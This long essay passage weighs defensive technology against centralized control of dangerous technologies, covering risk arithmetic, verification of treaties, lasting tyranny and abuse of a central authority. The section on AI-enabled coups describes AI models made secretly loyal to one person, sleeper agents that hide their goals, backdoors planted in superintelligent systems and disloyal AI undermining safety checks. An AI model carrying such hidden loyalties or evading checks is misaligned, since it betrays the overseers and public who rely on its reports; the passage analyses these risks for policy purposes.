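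A reader of the interview objected that secure computers do nothing to stop a plague, and that warfare today hugely favors attackers if one counts nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons make a city easy to destroy but a nuclear-armed country very dangerous to invade, so whether they favor attackers depends on the measure. The objection about plagues is more serious, and whether it succeeds depends on the route an attack has to take.

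Buterin's argument holds when an attack must pass through several domains. A cannon could break a town's wall, but the army still had to haul it there, feed its soldiers and hold the town afterward. Similarly, an AI that planned to release a pathogen might first have to break into an automated laboratory. Buterin points out that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligence succeeds by hacking.

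Suppose such an attack has three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so that the whole attack succeeds one time in a thousand. If advances in biology made one step certain to succeed, the chance would rise to 1 percent, but the other two steps would still stop 99 attacks in 100. The reference entry *Defense in depth* notes that when the chances of getting past each layer multiply in this way, halving any one of them halves the total risk.

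*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone, so humanity can prevent it, respond to it or survive it. A good response can therefore make up for poor prevention. But survival comes too late to avoid what Bostrom calls civilizational devastation, because 15 percent of the world's people may already be dead by then.

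Technologies can be governed separately when an attack requires only one of them. A trained biologist with a private laboratory doesn't need to hack anything, so more secure software would not hinder a biological attack.

### The weakest link

When there are several separate routes to disaster, their risks add up instead of multiplying. If domain *i* has a yearly risk *r*ᵢ and the risks are independent, the total is

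1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ).

If three domains each carry a yearly risk of disaster of 0.01 percent and a fourth carries a risk of 1 percent, the total is about 1.03 percent. Halving the risk in all three safe domains lowers the total only to about 1.015 percent, while halving it in the dangerous one lowers the total to about 0.53 percent. Over a century, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 36 percent with the first change and 59 percent with the second.

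Many fairly safe domains can also add up to a large danger. Ten domains with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent each produce a total yearly risk of about 1 percent, and a hundred produce about 9.5 percent. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad 2007) analyzes a contest in which the attacker needs to win on only one front, while the defender must hold them all. With enough fronts, the defender gains nothing on balance, even with an advantage on each front, and sometimes gives up without a fight. The model treats the attacker as a single player making calculated choices, which does not describe every terrorist. But it shows why Dai's objection is strong if AI opens many new lines of attack at once.

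Barnett and Scher reject a purely defensive strategy because defense would have to work in every relevant domain, which they call "a very strong requirement". They suggest that strict controls on the supply chains of potentially dangerous technologies could make the strategy more viable, though with much more government involvement. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he was open to slowing down specific sectors if the need became clear. Both positions therefore allow some technologies to be governed differently from others.

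The arithmetic also supports governing technologies separately, because this directs control to the domain where it does the most good. Some attackers would switch to other weapons, but this matters little if those weapons are much harder to use. Suppose central control cuts the risk in the dangerous domain from 1 to 0.1 percent, while attackers who switch double the combined risk in the other three domains from 0.03 to 0.06 percent. The total still falls from 1.03 to 0.16 percent.

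The partition must also last, and it could break down in four ways.

### A technology that serves every domain

In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that an AI might take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He matches each attack with its own kind of defense, but AI makes all three easier. A government that regulates by field would have to put AI in all of its categories or in none of them.

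Buterin thinks the world was fortunate that a clear line could be drawn around nuclear weapons. Governments built intrusive systems of control that stayed "tightly scoped" to a single danger, and he doesn't know what the equivalent would be for general AI. A line based on an AI system's purpose or character is hard to draw. Barnett and Scher think an agreement could not currently ban misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, while broadly permitting progress, because scientists cannot reliably tell which systems are misaligned.

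The best answer is to control inputs instead of uses, because inspectors can count specialized chips without knowing what anyone plans to do with them. Buterin would exempt whatever runs on ordinary consumer hardware, and he argues that this would preserve most of what people value in open models. People can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear, but only if the model is small enough for them to run themselves.

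Input control works well while dangerous systems need a data center, but it is crude because a limit on computing power slows medical research along with weapons research. It also stops working once those systems can run on ordinary computers. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that now needs a thousand times the power of a home computer would run on one in a little over six years, even if home computers did not improve. Governments would then have to extend control into people's homes or give it up.

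When a technology needs a second input to cause harm, controlling that input can extend the period of safety. A pathogen design on a laptop is harmless until someone obtains the DNA, so a government that has lost control of the software may still be able to control DNA synthesis. No similar control would stop an AI that causes harm entirely through software or persuasion.

### Technologies that change class

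New knowledge can make a safe field dangerous. In Buterin's example, attackers move from modifying the Covid virus to designing new pathogens, which are harder to detect. The same laboratory equipment could therefore belong in the free category one year and the controlled one the next. A dangerous field can also become safer, for example if powerful air cleaning sharply reduced the spread of most airborne diseases.

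Governments could respond by reclassifying technologies on a fixed schedule, as the planners of 1946 expected an atomic authority to do. How well this works depends on how quickly officials review technologies and put controls in place. Suppose a newly dangerous technique carries a 10 percent yearly risk of disaster until it is controlled. If officials review their list every two years and need another year to impose controls, the technique stays uncontrolled for two years on average, and the chance of disaster in that time is about 19 percent. With reviews every three months and controls that take one month, the chance is about 2 percent.

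Preparation can shorten the delay. In 2024, Buterin described the British government as doing little to regulate AI while learning to evaluate models, so that it could act intelligently at a critical moment. He wasn't sure there would be a clear sign that the moment had come.

Reclassifying a technology works much better for lifting controls than for imposing them late. Officials can release a technology whenever it becomes safe, but they can't recall a published method or easily collect machines that thousands of people already own. Scheduled review therefore helps when a dangerous technique still depends on something scarce. If all the ingredients are already common, reclassifying it achieves little without searches of private property.

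Governments also have to choose whether controls expire or continue when officials disagree. If controls expire unless renewed, one government could end the controls on a weapon by blocking renewal, but if they continue by default, an authority could keep them long after the danger has passed. Automatic expiry is reasonable for technologies whose misuse would be limited or reversible, but it is a poor rule for a pathogen that could kill billions.

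### An enforcer with power to spare

Buterin's main objection to a narrow ban is that only very powerful institutions could enforce it, because an AI just short of one that kills everyone could earn trillions of dollars or help a country take over the world. Once such institutions existed, many groups would try to seize them for other purposes. He supports genetic engineering that makes people more intelligent, and imagines that an authority created to ban superintelligence might go on to ban that too. Wiblin answered that everyone could at least agree that such an expansion was an unwanted side effect. That is probably true, but whoever controlled the authority later could ignore that agreement.

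Sharing enforcement among states is the most promising answer. Buterin's plan for AI hardware does this by requiring weekly signatures from three international bodies. To prevent the bodies from signing in secret, *d/acc* adds an option for the chips to require proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

Under this plan, the hardware needs signatures from all three bodies, so none can permit its use alone, but any one could shut it down everywhere or threaten to do so to win concessions on something else. Suppose hostile interests have a 5 percent chance of capturing each body, independently of the others.

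| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance that captured bodies could stop all the hardware | Chance that captured bodies could defeat a justified pause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Any two | 0.7 percent | 0.7 percent |

Requiring only two signatures seems the better compromise, unless a failed pause would be far worse than a malicious one.

No arrangement of signatures would constrain a country that builds its own chips. Someone would have to impose sanctions or use force, and an alliance that can coerce a major power on this issue can probably do so on others. Barnett and Scher, who favor an internationally agreed halt, rate the risk of harmful lock-in as moderate under such a halt or light regulation, and high under an American project to control AI alone. These ratings are their own judgments, but they fit the view that shared control is less dangerous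 than one country's control.

The mandate also has to stay small. Buterin thinks countries accepted the United Nations partly because its founders kept it weak and did not try to settle every question of human rights at once. He recommends a similarly minimal idea of AI safety. A weak institution is easier to join but less able to enforce its rules, so shared enforcement works best where controlling a bottleneck provides most of the control needed. Inspectors who watch a few chip factories need much less power than police who watch every laboratory, though their authority still needs safeguards against abuse.

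### Defenses that hide violations

Securing a country's computers and buildings also makes them harder to inspect. Encryption that protects a hospital's records can also protect the records of a forbidden experiment, and a data center that can withstand sabotage can keep out inspectors. Letting people build defenses freely in the safe domains can therefore weaken control over the dangerous one.

A partition depends on inspectors finding and stopping a violation before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher call the time a country needs to advance secretly past the permitted level its "breakout time". If breakout takes six months, a partition can survive when inspectors need two months to detect a violation and two more to stop it. It fails if better concealment raises the detection time to eight months.

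The best answer is verification that reveals only whether a party has complied. The owner of a data center could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its computing stayed below an agreed limit, without disclosing the program or the data. Barnett and Scher suggest another method, using an AI to do the monitoring and then wiping its memory. The AI could read a laboratory's confidential files and report only whether it found a violation.

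Such methods would remove an honest country's best reason to refuse inspection, the risk to its secrets. They would not expose an undeclared site, because a proof about one set of computers doesn't cover any others. Private verification therefore has to be combined with a count of the physical items a secret site would need, such as chips. The monitoring equipment might also contain a hidden flaw, so both sides would need to examine it before trusting its reports. Countries could also lengthen breakout times. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling some data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the treaty of 1922. This would give inspectors more time without requiring anyone to weaken encryption, but countries would lose useful computing power.

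### When a mixed balance supports mixed governance

The strength of the case for partition depends on how many domains are dangerous. The table below assumes four domains in which central control removes 90 percent of the risk. The yearly risk is 1 percent in a dangerous domain and 0.01 percent in a safe one.

| Total yearly risk | No dangerous domain | One dangerous domain | Four dangerous domains |
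|---|---|---|---|
| **No central control** | 0.04 percent | 1.03 percent | 3.94 percent |
| **Control of one domain, the most dangerous if they differ** | 0.03 percent | 0.13 percent | 3.07 percent |
| **Control of all four** | 0.004 percent | 0.10 percent | 0.40 percent |

If only one of the four domains is dangerous, controlling that domain alone reduces risk nearly as much as controlling all four. Extending control to the other three lowers yearly risk by only about 0.03 percentage points, so it is a mistake if the wider authority adds more than that to the risk of something equally bad, such as a permanent tyranny. This case supports centralized control of the dangerous technology and pluralistic governance of the others, provided that the dangerous technology depends on something scarce, officials can reclassify it before it spreads, and inspectors can detect violations without intruding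 on the rest of life.

A mixed balance pushes toward centralized security when there are many dangerous domains, or when a tool useful in all of them runs on ordinary computers and no later step in an attack requires anything scarce. The authority would then have to watch so many people and places that little would remain outside its oversight. A mixed balance pushes toward a pluralistic order when every serious attack has to pass through a domain where defense is strong, or when protection in the dangerous domain improves until it resembles protection in the others. In the table's example, central control would then reduce yearly risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, and even a small chance of abuse could outweigh that benefit.

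## Whether a world where defense wins protects tyrants and hidden weapons

If protection became strong in every domain that matters, both free societies and cruel governments would be hard to destroy. From 1975 to 1979 the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million Cambodians, about a fifth of the population, and the killing ended because Vietnam invaded. If no army had been able to cross Cambodia's borders, the killing might have continued.

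Defense dominance means that holding a territory and protecting what is inside it is much easier than breaking in. The argument that this is itself dangerous has two parts. If outsiders cannot invade a state, they cannot force its rulers to stop a massacre, and rulers who are also secure against their own people may keep power indefinitely. Strong defenses also hinder inspectors, so a well-protected government could secretly develop a weapon that overcomes everyone else's defenses.

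### Whose defense

Whether easy defense helps tyrants depends on who is defending against whom.

| Defender | Attacker | Example | Effect on tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | A government | The hill peoples of Zomia, whom lowland states could rarely reach | Restrains it, because people can resist or get away |
| A state | Other states | Switzerland behind its mountains | Shelters free and cruel governments alike |
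| A ruler | The people under him | A feudal lord in his castle | Entrenches it |

Buterin's contrast in *d/acc* between Switzerland or Zomia and the feudal castle is useful, but besides its mountains, Switzerland had an army made up mostly of citizens who kept their weapons at home. A government that wanted to oppress the Swiss would have had to rely on those citizens to do it. The mountains would protect a dictatorship just as well if its army were a professional guard loyal to one family.

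Weakening a ruler's defenses doesn't necessarily free the ruler's subjects. Once cannons could breach castle walls, kings who could afford siege guns gained more than peasants did.

Modern technologies also differ in whom they protect. Phone encryption protects the phone's owner from the government, a missile shield protects a state, and loyal robot soldiers would protect a ruler. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, but he cannot decide what governments buy. A dictator has good reason to pay for border defenses and robot soldiers while banning private encryption. Defense could therefore become easier in general while the dictator's subjects became more exposed to him.

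Rulers have so far had to depend on other people to protect them from their subjects, and this has been their great weakness. In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

### How past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined whether such regimes could last in his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, typically through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. More than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks only a small part of the brutality was necessary to keep power.

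In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, which suggests to him that a regime's survival depends mainly on choosing successors who still believe in its ideology. A regime could keep future leaders loyal by isolating them from freer countries, but isolation would leave it dangerously behind its rivals, so as long as free countries exist, it has to let in influences that weaken its leaders' faith.

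This dilemma depends on falling behind being dangerous. If no rival could use its lead to conquer a totalitarian state, the state's government could seal its borders and accept stagnation. Strong defenses would therefore remove the threat of invasion and weaken the pressure from other countries' example.

George Orwell imagined something similar in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three super-states cannot conquer one another and keep each other in power through endless war. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan rejects Orwell's claim that poverty keeps the population docile, but agrees that fear of foreign enemies sustains such regimes. Although a novel is not evidence that this would happen, Orwell's describes how several tyrannies could last without any of them ruling the world.

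Caplan considers movement toward world government the great political danger. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan's doesn't cover a lasting tyranny confined to one well-defended country.

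### What AI could make permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution could work as follows:

1. It stores its goals in digital minds, with many copies in different places and error correction to keep them exact.
2. When a new situation makes the goals unclear, it starts a fresh copy of an original mind and asks for a ruling. The fresh copy has had no time to drift from the founders' values.
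3. AI systems that share the goals do all the essential work, including that of the army and the police, so no human supporters are in a position to desert.

These steps would remove several causes of past collapses, including rebellion and the death of leaders. It is unclear how much each has mattered. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, a dictator who didn't age would still need loyal forces, which makes automating the army more worrying than longer life.

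Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly assume there is no outside pressure, since their main case is an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. They discuss defense directly when they consider contact with alien civilizations. They write that each territory could stay locked in if nobody could threaten occupied territory. The same logic would apply to countries on Earth if their defenses were that strong.

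They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they do not regard it as always bad. People might want to make basic rights permanent, or to prevent an institution from changing except through a few approved means, such as democratic voting.

Conquest has been an important reason why political regimes change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that lasting defense dominance could end conquest even if no country ruled the others. A single country could use AI to enforce its constitution indefinitely if it kept its share of world power. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

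MacAskill acknowledges that earlier periods of easy defense ended when attackers found ways to overcome castles and trenches, but he thinks a future one might not end if it lasts until technological maturity. Similarly, if star systems in space are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them forever, so a decision to auction them or let people claim them on arrival could permanently fix the distribution of power. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes the result as a "permanently stable concentration of power", though power would be concentrated only if there were few first owners.

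A regime can become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to become secure for the next 20, then for 40 more, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10 percent in every period, the regime has about a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten, which span some 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

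A simple model shows what this could do to a world of many countries. Let *f* be the yearly chance that a free country becomes a tyranny, and *r* the yearly chance that a tyranny becomes free. Over a long time, the share of countries under tyranny approaches

*f* / (*f* + *r*).

If *f* is 0.5 percent and *r* is 2 percent, the share is 20 percent. If stronger defenses for rulers cut *r* to 0.1 percent and change nothing else, the share rises to 83 percent. If citizens also gain protection that cuts *f* to 0.05 percent, the share falls to 33 percent. If tyrannies never fall, every country eventually becomes one, however rarely free countries fail. The numbers are invented, but they show why a defense-dominant world has to make free governments almost as durable as tyrannies.

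### Weapons behind walls

Several times, governments have bombed sites where they suspected a rival was working toward nuclear weapons. The results depended heavily on whether the site was exposed, hidden or buried.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which stood above ground near Baghdad, in a single raid. Historians disagree about how determined Iraq had been to build a bomb before then. Afterward Iraq put far more money and people into enriching uranium in secret. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, but inspectors found more than twenty after Iraq's defeat.

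On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Syria had disguised it and not surrounded it with conspicuous air defenses, presumably because they would have attracted attention. This made it easy to destroy once Israel discovered it, and there is no public evidence that Syria tried to replace it.

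Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western governments revealed its existence in 2009. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on it, a type that no other country has. The bombs did serious damage. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program from the wider attack at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to check that material for five months, so outsiders knew less about Iran's uranium after the attack than before.

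Fortifying a secret weapons site has made it harder to hide, because spies look for fortifications. Syria gave up protection for secrecy, and Iran had to rely on the mountain above Fordow once the site was discovered. If every factory and hospital were strongly protected, fortifications would no longer make a weapons site stand out, and a government could hide the site and protect it at the same time.

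Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each of a program's *n* sites and a 90 percent chance of destroying any site it finds. If the sites are independent, the chance of destroying them all is (0.9 × 0.9)ⁿ, which is 81 percent for one site and 35 percent for five. If burying the sites lowers the chance of destroying each one found to 30 percent, those figures fall to 27 percent and 0.14 percent. Destroying some of the sites can still delay the program, but the delay is of limited value if the rebuilt program is harder to find.

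Strikes on secret weapons laboratories also work only if attackers can get past defenses. Countries that can destroy one another's laboratories can usually destroy other buildings too, so keeping everyone vulnerable to police secret weapons would give up much of the safety that defense was supposed to provide.

The danger of a hidden weapon is greatest before technology matures, while there are still new weapons to discover. A tyranny can be permanently impregnable only if defense has the advantage once technology has matured. The two dangers therefore belong mostly to different periods. They could still coincide if defenses stopped invasion but not destruction, because a tyrant could then be impossible to remove and still be able to kill millions of people abroad.

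The best remedy is to agree on verification before countries finish building their defenses. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty and let each other verify this. The treaty could be enforced without foreign soldiers, but verifying it would require a reliable way to read an AI's goals, which does not exist yet. It also would not constrain a country that refuses to sign.

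### North Korea

North Korea comes closest to a tyranny that outsiders cannot attack. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry found that the government was committing crimes against humanity, and no outside power has been able to make it stop.

North Korea owes its security to the threat of retaliation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor but feared a war in which artillery would devastate Seoul, and North Korea has since built nuclear weapons. For the people living there, this threat has much the same effect as a strong defense, because both discourage outsiders from intervening.

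*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, published in 2010, applied research on authoritarian control to North Korea and correctly predicted that the regime would remain resilient. North Korea has also fallen very far behind South Korea without losing its independence, which supports the suspicion that a secure tyranny can survive stagnation. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so even exposure to the outside world seems not to have weakened the leadership much. But North Korea is only one country and has Chinese support, and many other dictatorships have fallen without an invasion.

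### How well the replies hold up

Rulers who are safe from attack have less reason to arm. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their bombs. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 as threats from abroad faded, though its white government also expected to lose power soon. Real protection should therefore remove one common motive for secret programs, but rulers might still want weapons out of ambition or to give their army prestige at home. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* expected that easing outside threats would have only a limited effect on North Korea. Protection would reduce the number of hidden programs, but one successful program could be enough to end the defense-dominant era.

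People may also leave. More than 2.5 million left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after which the flow nearly stopped. About a thousand North Koreans reached the South in 2019, but fewer than a hundred did in 2021, after North Korea sealed its borders during the pandemic. Emigration restrains rulers only where people can get past the border guards, so this reply holds only if technology protects individuals rather than mainly states.

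Ideas from abroad may threaten future dictatorships less than they threatened past ones. Contact with richer and freer countries helped undermine belief in Soviet communism, but ideas bring down a government by changing the minds of people it depends on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a regime with truly loyal AI systems would have little need for censorship, because the population could not threaten it, whatever people believed. MacAskill adds that rulers might design the next generation to approve of them.

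War has seldom produced free government, so a world without invasions might lose little freedom. West Germany and Japan became democracies under occupation, but the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan after twenty years of foreign intervention, and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia led to another one-party state. That invasion did end the Khmer Rouge's massacres, however, so this record doesn't answer the objection that nobody could stop a massacre in a world where defense wins. A better reply is that easy invasion also helps tyrants, since it let Germany occupy most of Europe and murder millions of people there. Over the twentieth century, conquest probably spread more mass killing than it ended.

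An impregnable tyranny could also be worse if it were a singleton, since no free country would remain to shelter refugees. Suppose there are a hundred equally large countries, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. At least one almost certainly will, and on average a tenth of humanity will live under tyranny. A world government with the same 10 percent chance produces the same average, but if it becomes a tyranny, everyone will live under it. Someone who counts only the average number of victims should therefore be indifferent between the two, while someone who gives extra weight to preserving some free societies should prefer the hundred countries.

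That comparison assumes that countries become tyrannies independently of one another. If every government buys the same robot soldiers and surveillance systems, many countries could turn into tyrannies for the same reason and at about the same time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists stopping democracies from becoming autocratic as one of its main ways to prevent autocracy after AGI. This would matter more in a defense-dominant world than it does now, because neighbors could do so little once a country had become a tyranny. The most useful safeguard is to prevent a country's army and police from becoming loyal to one person, and to do so while its citizens can still object.

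## Whether a central authority can be kept from abuse

Keeping soldiers and police from becoming loyal to one person would matter even more in a world authority, because no rival army could oppose it. Doubts about whether this can be done may explain much of the dispute over centralized security, since people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can still disagree about whether anybody should have the power to control it.

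### Technology or trust

In his 2024 interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin wondered whether the underlying disagreement about AI was over authority, although the public argument seemed to concern technical questions, such as whether an AI might deceive its developers. Some people see central control as the greatest danger and hate any argument that leads toward it. Others, with whom Wiblin had somewhat more sympathy, find central control worrying but possibly the lesser evil. Buterin agreed.

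Wiblin traced his trust to growing up in Australia, where the authorities did stupid things but were rarely malevolent. Buterin, who comes from Russia, replied that police there let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or months later.

Buterin added that governments distrust one another just as citizens distrust governments. Countries that ban American technology may want to spy on their own people through local products, but they also fear American spying. Many people might accept their own government running the world, so he suggested imagining that a dice roll chose which major government took over, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one. A plan for a central authority therefore has to reassure governments too, which the American plan of 1946 failed to do.

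A person's trust in a central authority depends on their upbringing, but that doesn't show whether the trust is justified. Distrust is also an estimate of how often powerful institutions harm the people under them, and evidence can change that estimate.

### The case against the center

Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a faction could capture a world government permanently. If the chance of capture is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one capture over a thousand years is about 63 percent.

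An authority can also go wrong without anyone seizing it. Bostrom thinks an institution so distant from ordinary people might become sluggish or drift from the public interest. An intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone else. In the worst case he considers, a ruler kills much of the population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Robot police could put down the revolts and robot workers could keep the economy running, although he adds that having robots would often give the ruler less reason to kill.

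*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. One also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. A world authority would have no rivals, which explains why correction might fail. It is harder to show that the people in charge would do serious harm.

Buterin's view that the center is often the source of risk rests on three examples from Covid in *d/acc*, and they are not equally secure:

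- Whether government-funded virus research caused the pandemic is disputed. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another, and those that favor a laboratory origin do so with low or moderate confidence.
- The World Health Organization's delay in acknowledging airborne spread is well documented. The organization told the public in March 2020 that the disease was not airborne, and plainly used the word only at the end of 2021.
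- Buterin also says compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates led to a lasting political backlash. There clearly was a backlash, but people dispute how much of it the mandates caused and whether it outweighed the lives they saved.

The airborne example is the most useful. Japan's government was advising people to avoid poorly ventilated spaces in early 2020, and it could do so because the World Health Organization only gives advice. An authority able to enforce its mistaken view might have stopped Japan from doing so. The laboratory example is weaker even if the suspicion is true, because no central authority was restraining that research. It could just as well support stricter international control.

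### How AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even in an established democracy, a head of state could stop depending on human supporters by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.

The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them controlled military robots that had passed every safety test. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

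Finally, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that hacking an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most other attacks only disable an army. A single engineer could start what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls a "snap coup" by hiding a backdoor in a superintelligent system.

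These predictions concern AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and most also assume that governments and armies come to depend on it. But they bear on centralized security because Forethought argues that a single national AI project would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside the project would understand its technology well enough to check for secret loyalties. The project's own checks would be unreliable because the AI systems performing them might also be disloyal. No rival developer would have an equally capable AI to monitor the project's systems.

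Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless this is needed to reduce other risks. It accepts that a single project could reduce racing and make theft harder. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends a middle course between secrecy and public release, giving several government bodies, auditors or other trusted parties access and having them watch one another. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but argues that this becomes harder once the safeguards are established, and that leaders may not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

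### Revealing only what a decision needs

The main reply to these fears is structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for systems that enforce rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is inside. A driver's license, by contrast, shows a doorman the holder's name and address when he only needs to know whether the person is old enough to enter.

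Bostrom would also require several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system could operate. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and resists misuse, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Screening DNA orders shows how this can work. A company that makes DNA needs to know whether an order contains a dangerous sequence, but the customer may want to keep a valuable design secret. The list of dangerous sequences should also stay secret, because it could guide an attacker. The nonprofit SecureDNA screens orders roughly as follows.

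1. Three independent key holders each keep a secret number: *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃. The full key, *k*, is their sum, and nobody ever puts it together.
2. A database holds each dangerous sequence in scrambled form. A public function H turns a sequence *s* into a number, and the scrambled form is H(*s*)^*k*. The arithmetic is of a special kind in which nobody can feasibly work backward to find *k*.
3. The company's computer cuts the order into overlapping pieces of 30 letters. An order of 3,000 letters has 2,971 of them. For each piece *w*, the computer picks a random number *r* and sends H(*w*)^*r* to the key holders, who cannot tell what *w* is.
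4. Each key holder raises this to the power of its own secret number and returns the result. The computer multiplies the three answers:

   H(*w*)^(*rk*₁) × H(*w*)^(*rk*₂) × H(*w*)^(*rk*₃) = H(*w*)^(*rk*)

5. The computer removes *r*, which leaves H(*w*)^*k*, and sends this to the database. If it matches an entry, a reviewer examines the order. Otherwise the company makes the DNA, and nobody outside the company has seen the design.

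There are about 10¹⁸ possible 30-letter pieces of DNA, so even with a billion entries on the list, only about one in 390,000 orders of 3,000 random letters would match by chance. Real DNA is not random, and harmless organisms share some stretches with dangerous ones, so reviewers would still see false alarms.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts. The table applies them to DNA screening.

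| Part | What it requires | In DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | Key holders receive only disguised pieces |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the original | The database owner learns only about matches |
| Input verification | The information is genuine | The machine that makes the DNA confirms that it is the DNA the company screened |
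| Output verification | The processing followed the rules | Auditors confirm that the database contains the approved list |
| Flow governance | Only the right parties can change the rules | Several bodies must approve changes to the list |

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that privacy-enhancing technologies let small actors audit information they are not allowed to see, so a small country could check on a powerful one.

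### What the safeguards cannot guarantee

The screening system searches for whatever sequences are on its list. Because the list is secret, officials could add harmless but politically inconvenient sequences without customers seeing the change. Auditors can object, but the mathematics behind the system provides no way to determine which sequences belong on the list.

All three key holders could also collude with the database owner, combining their numbers to scramble every published gene and look for matches in the records of past orders. Adding more key holders helps only if they are independent. If five key holders each have an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is about 1 in 3 million. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that one government controls all five, the overall risk is about 1 percent. Secretly loyal AI could likewise give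 one party control of all five if they all relied on the same developer's models.

A government can also use force. Soldiers could seize the keys, or officials could ignore the system and order companies to hand over their designs. Bostrom adds that even an uncorrupted system might inspire other governments to build versions without its democratic safeguards.

These weaknesses are tolerable in DNA screening, where the question is precise and the main power is to stop an order. They are much more serious in Bostrom's Panopticon. Deciding whether someone is preparing an attack takes judgment, and a government could quietly change how the software classifies people. The authority would also need police strong enough to stop anyone in the world, and hiding data from those police would not prevent a ruler from using them for other purposes. Structured transparency therefore helps a partitioned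 architecture more than it helps universal surveillance.

### A careful project or a panicked one

Bostrom also argues that the safeguards need not be perfect. A well-intentioned surveillance project might reduce the total risk even if it carried a serious risk of totalitarianism, because a careful project begun in a calm period could prevent a more dangerous one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis.

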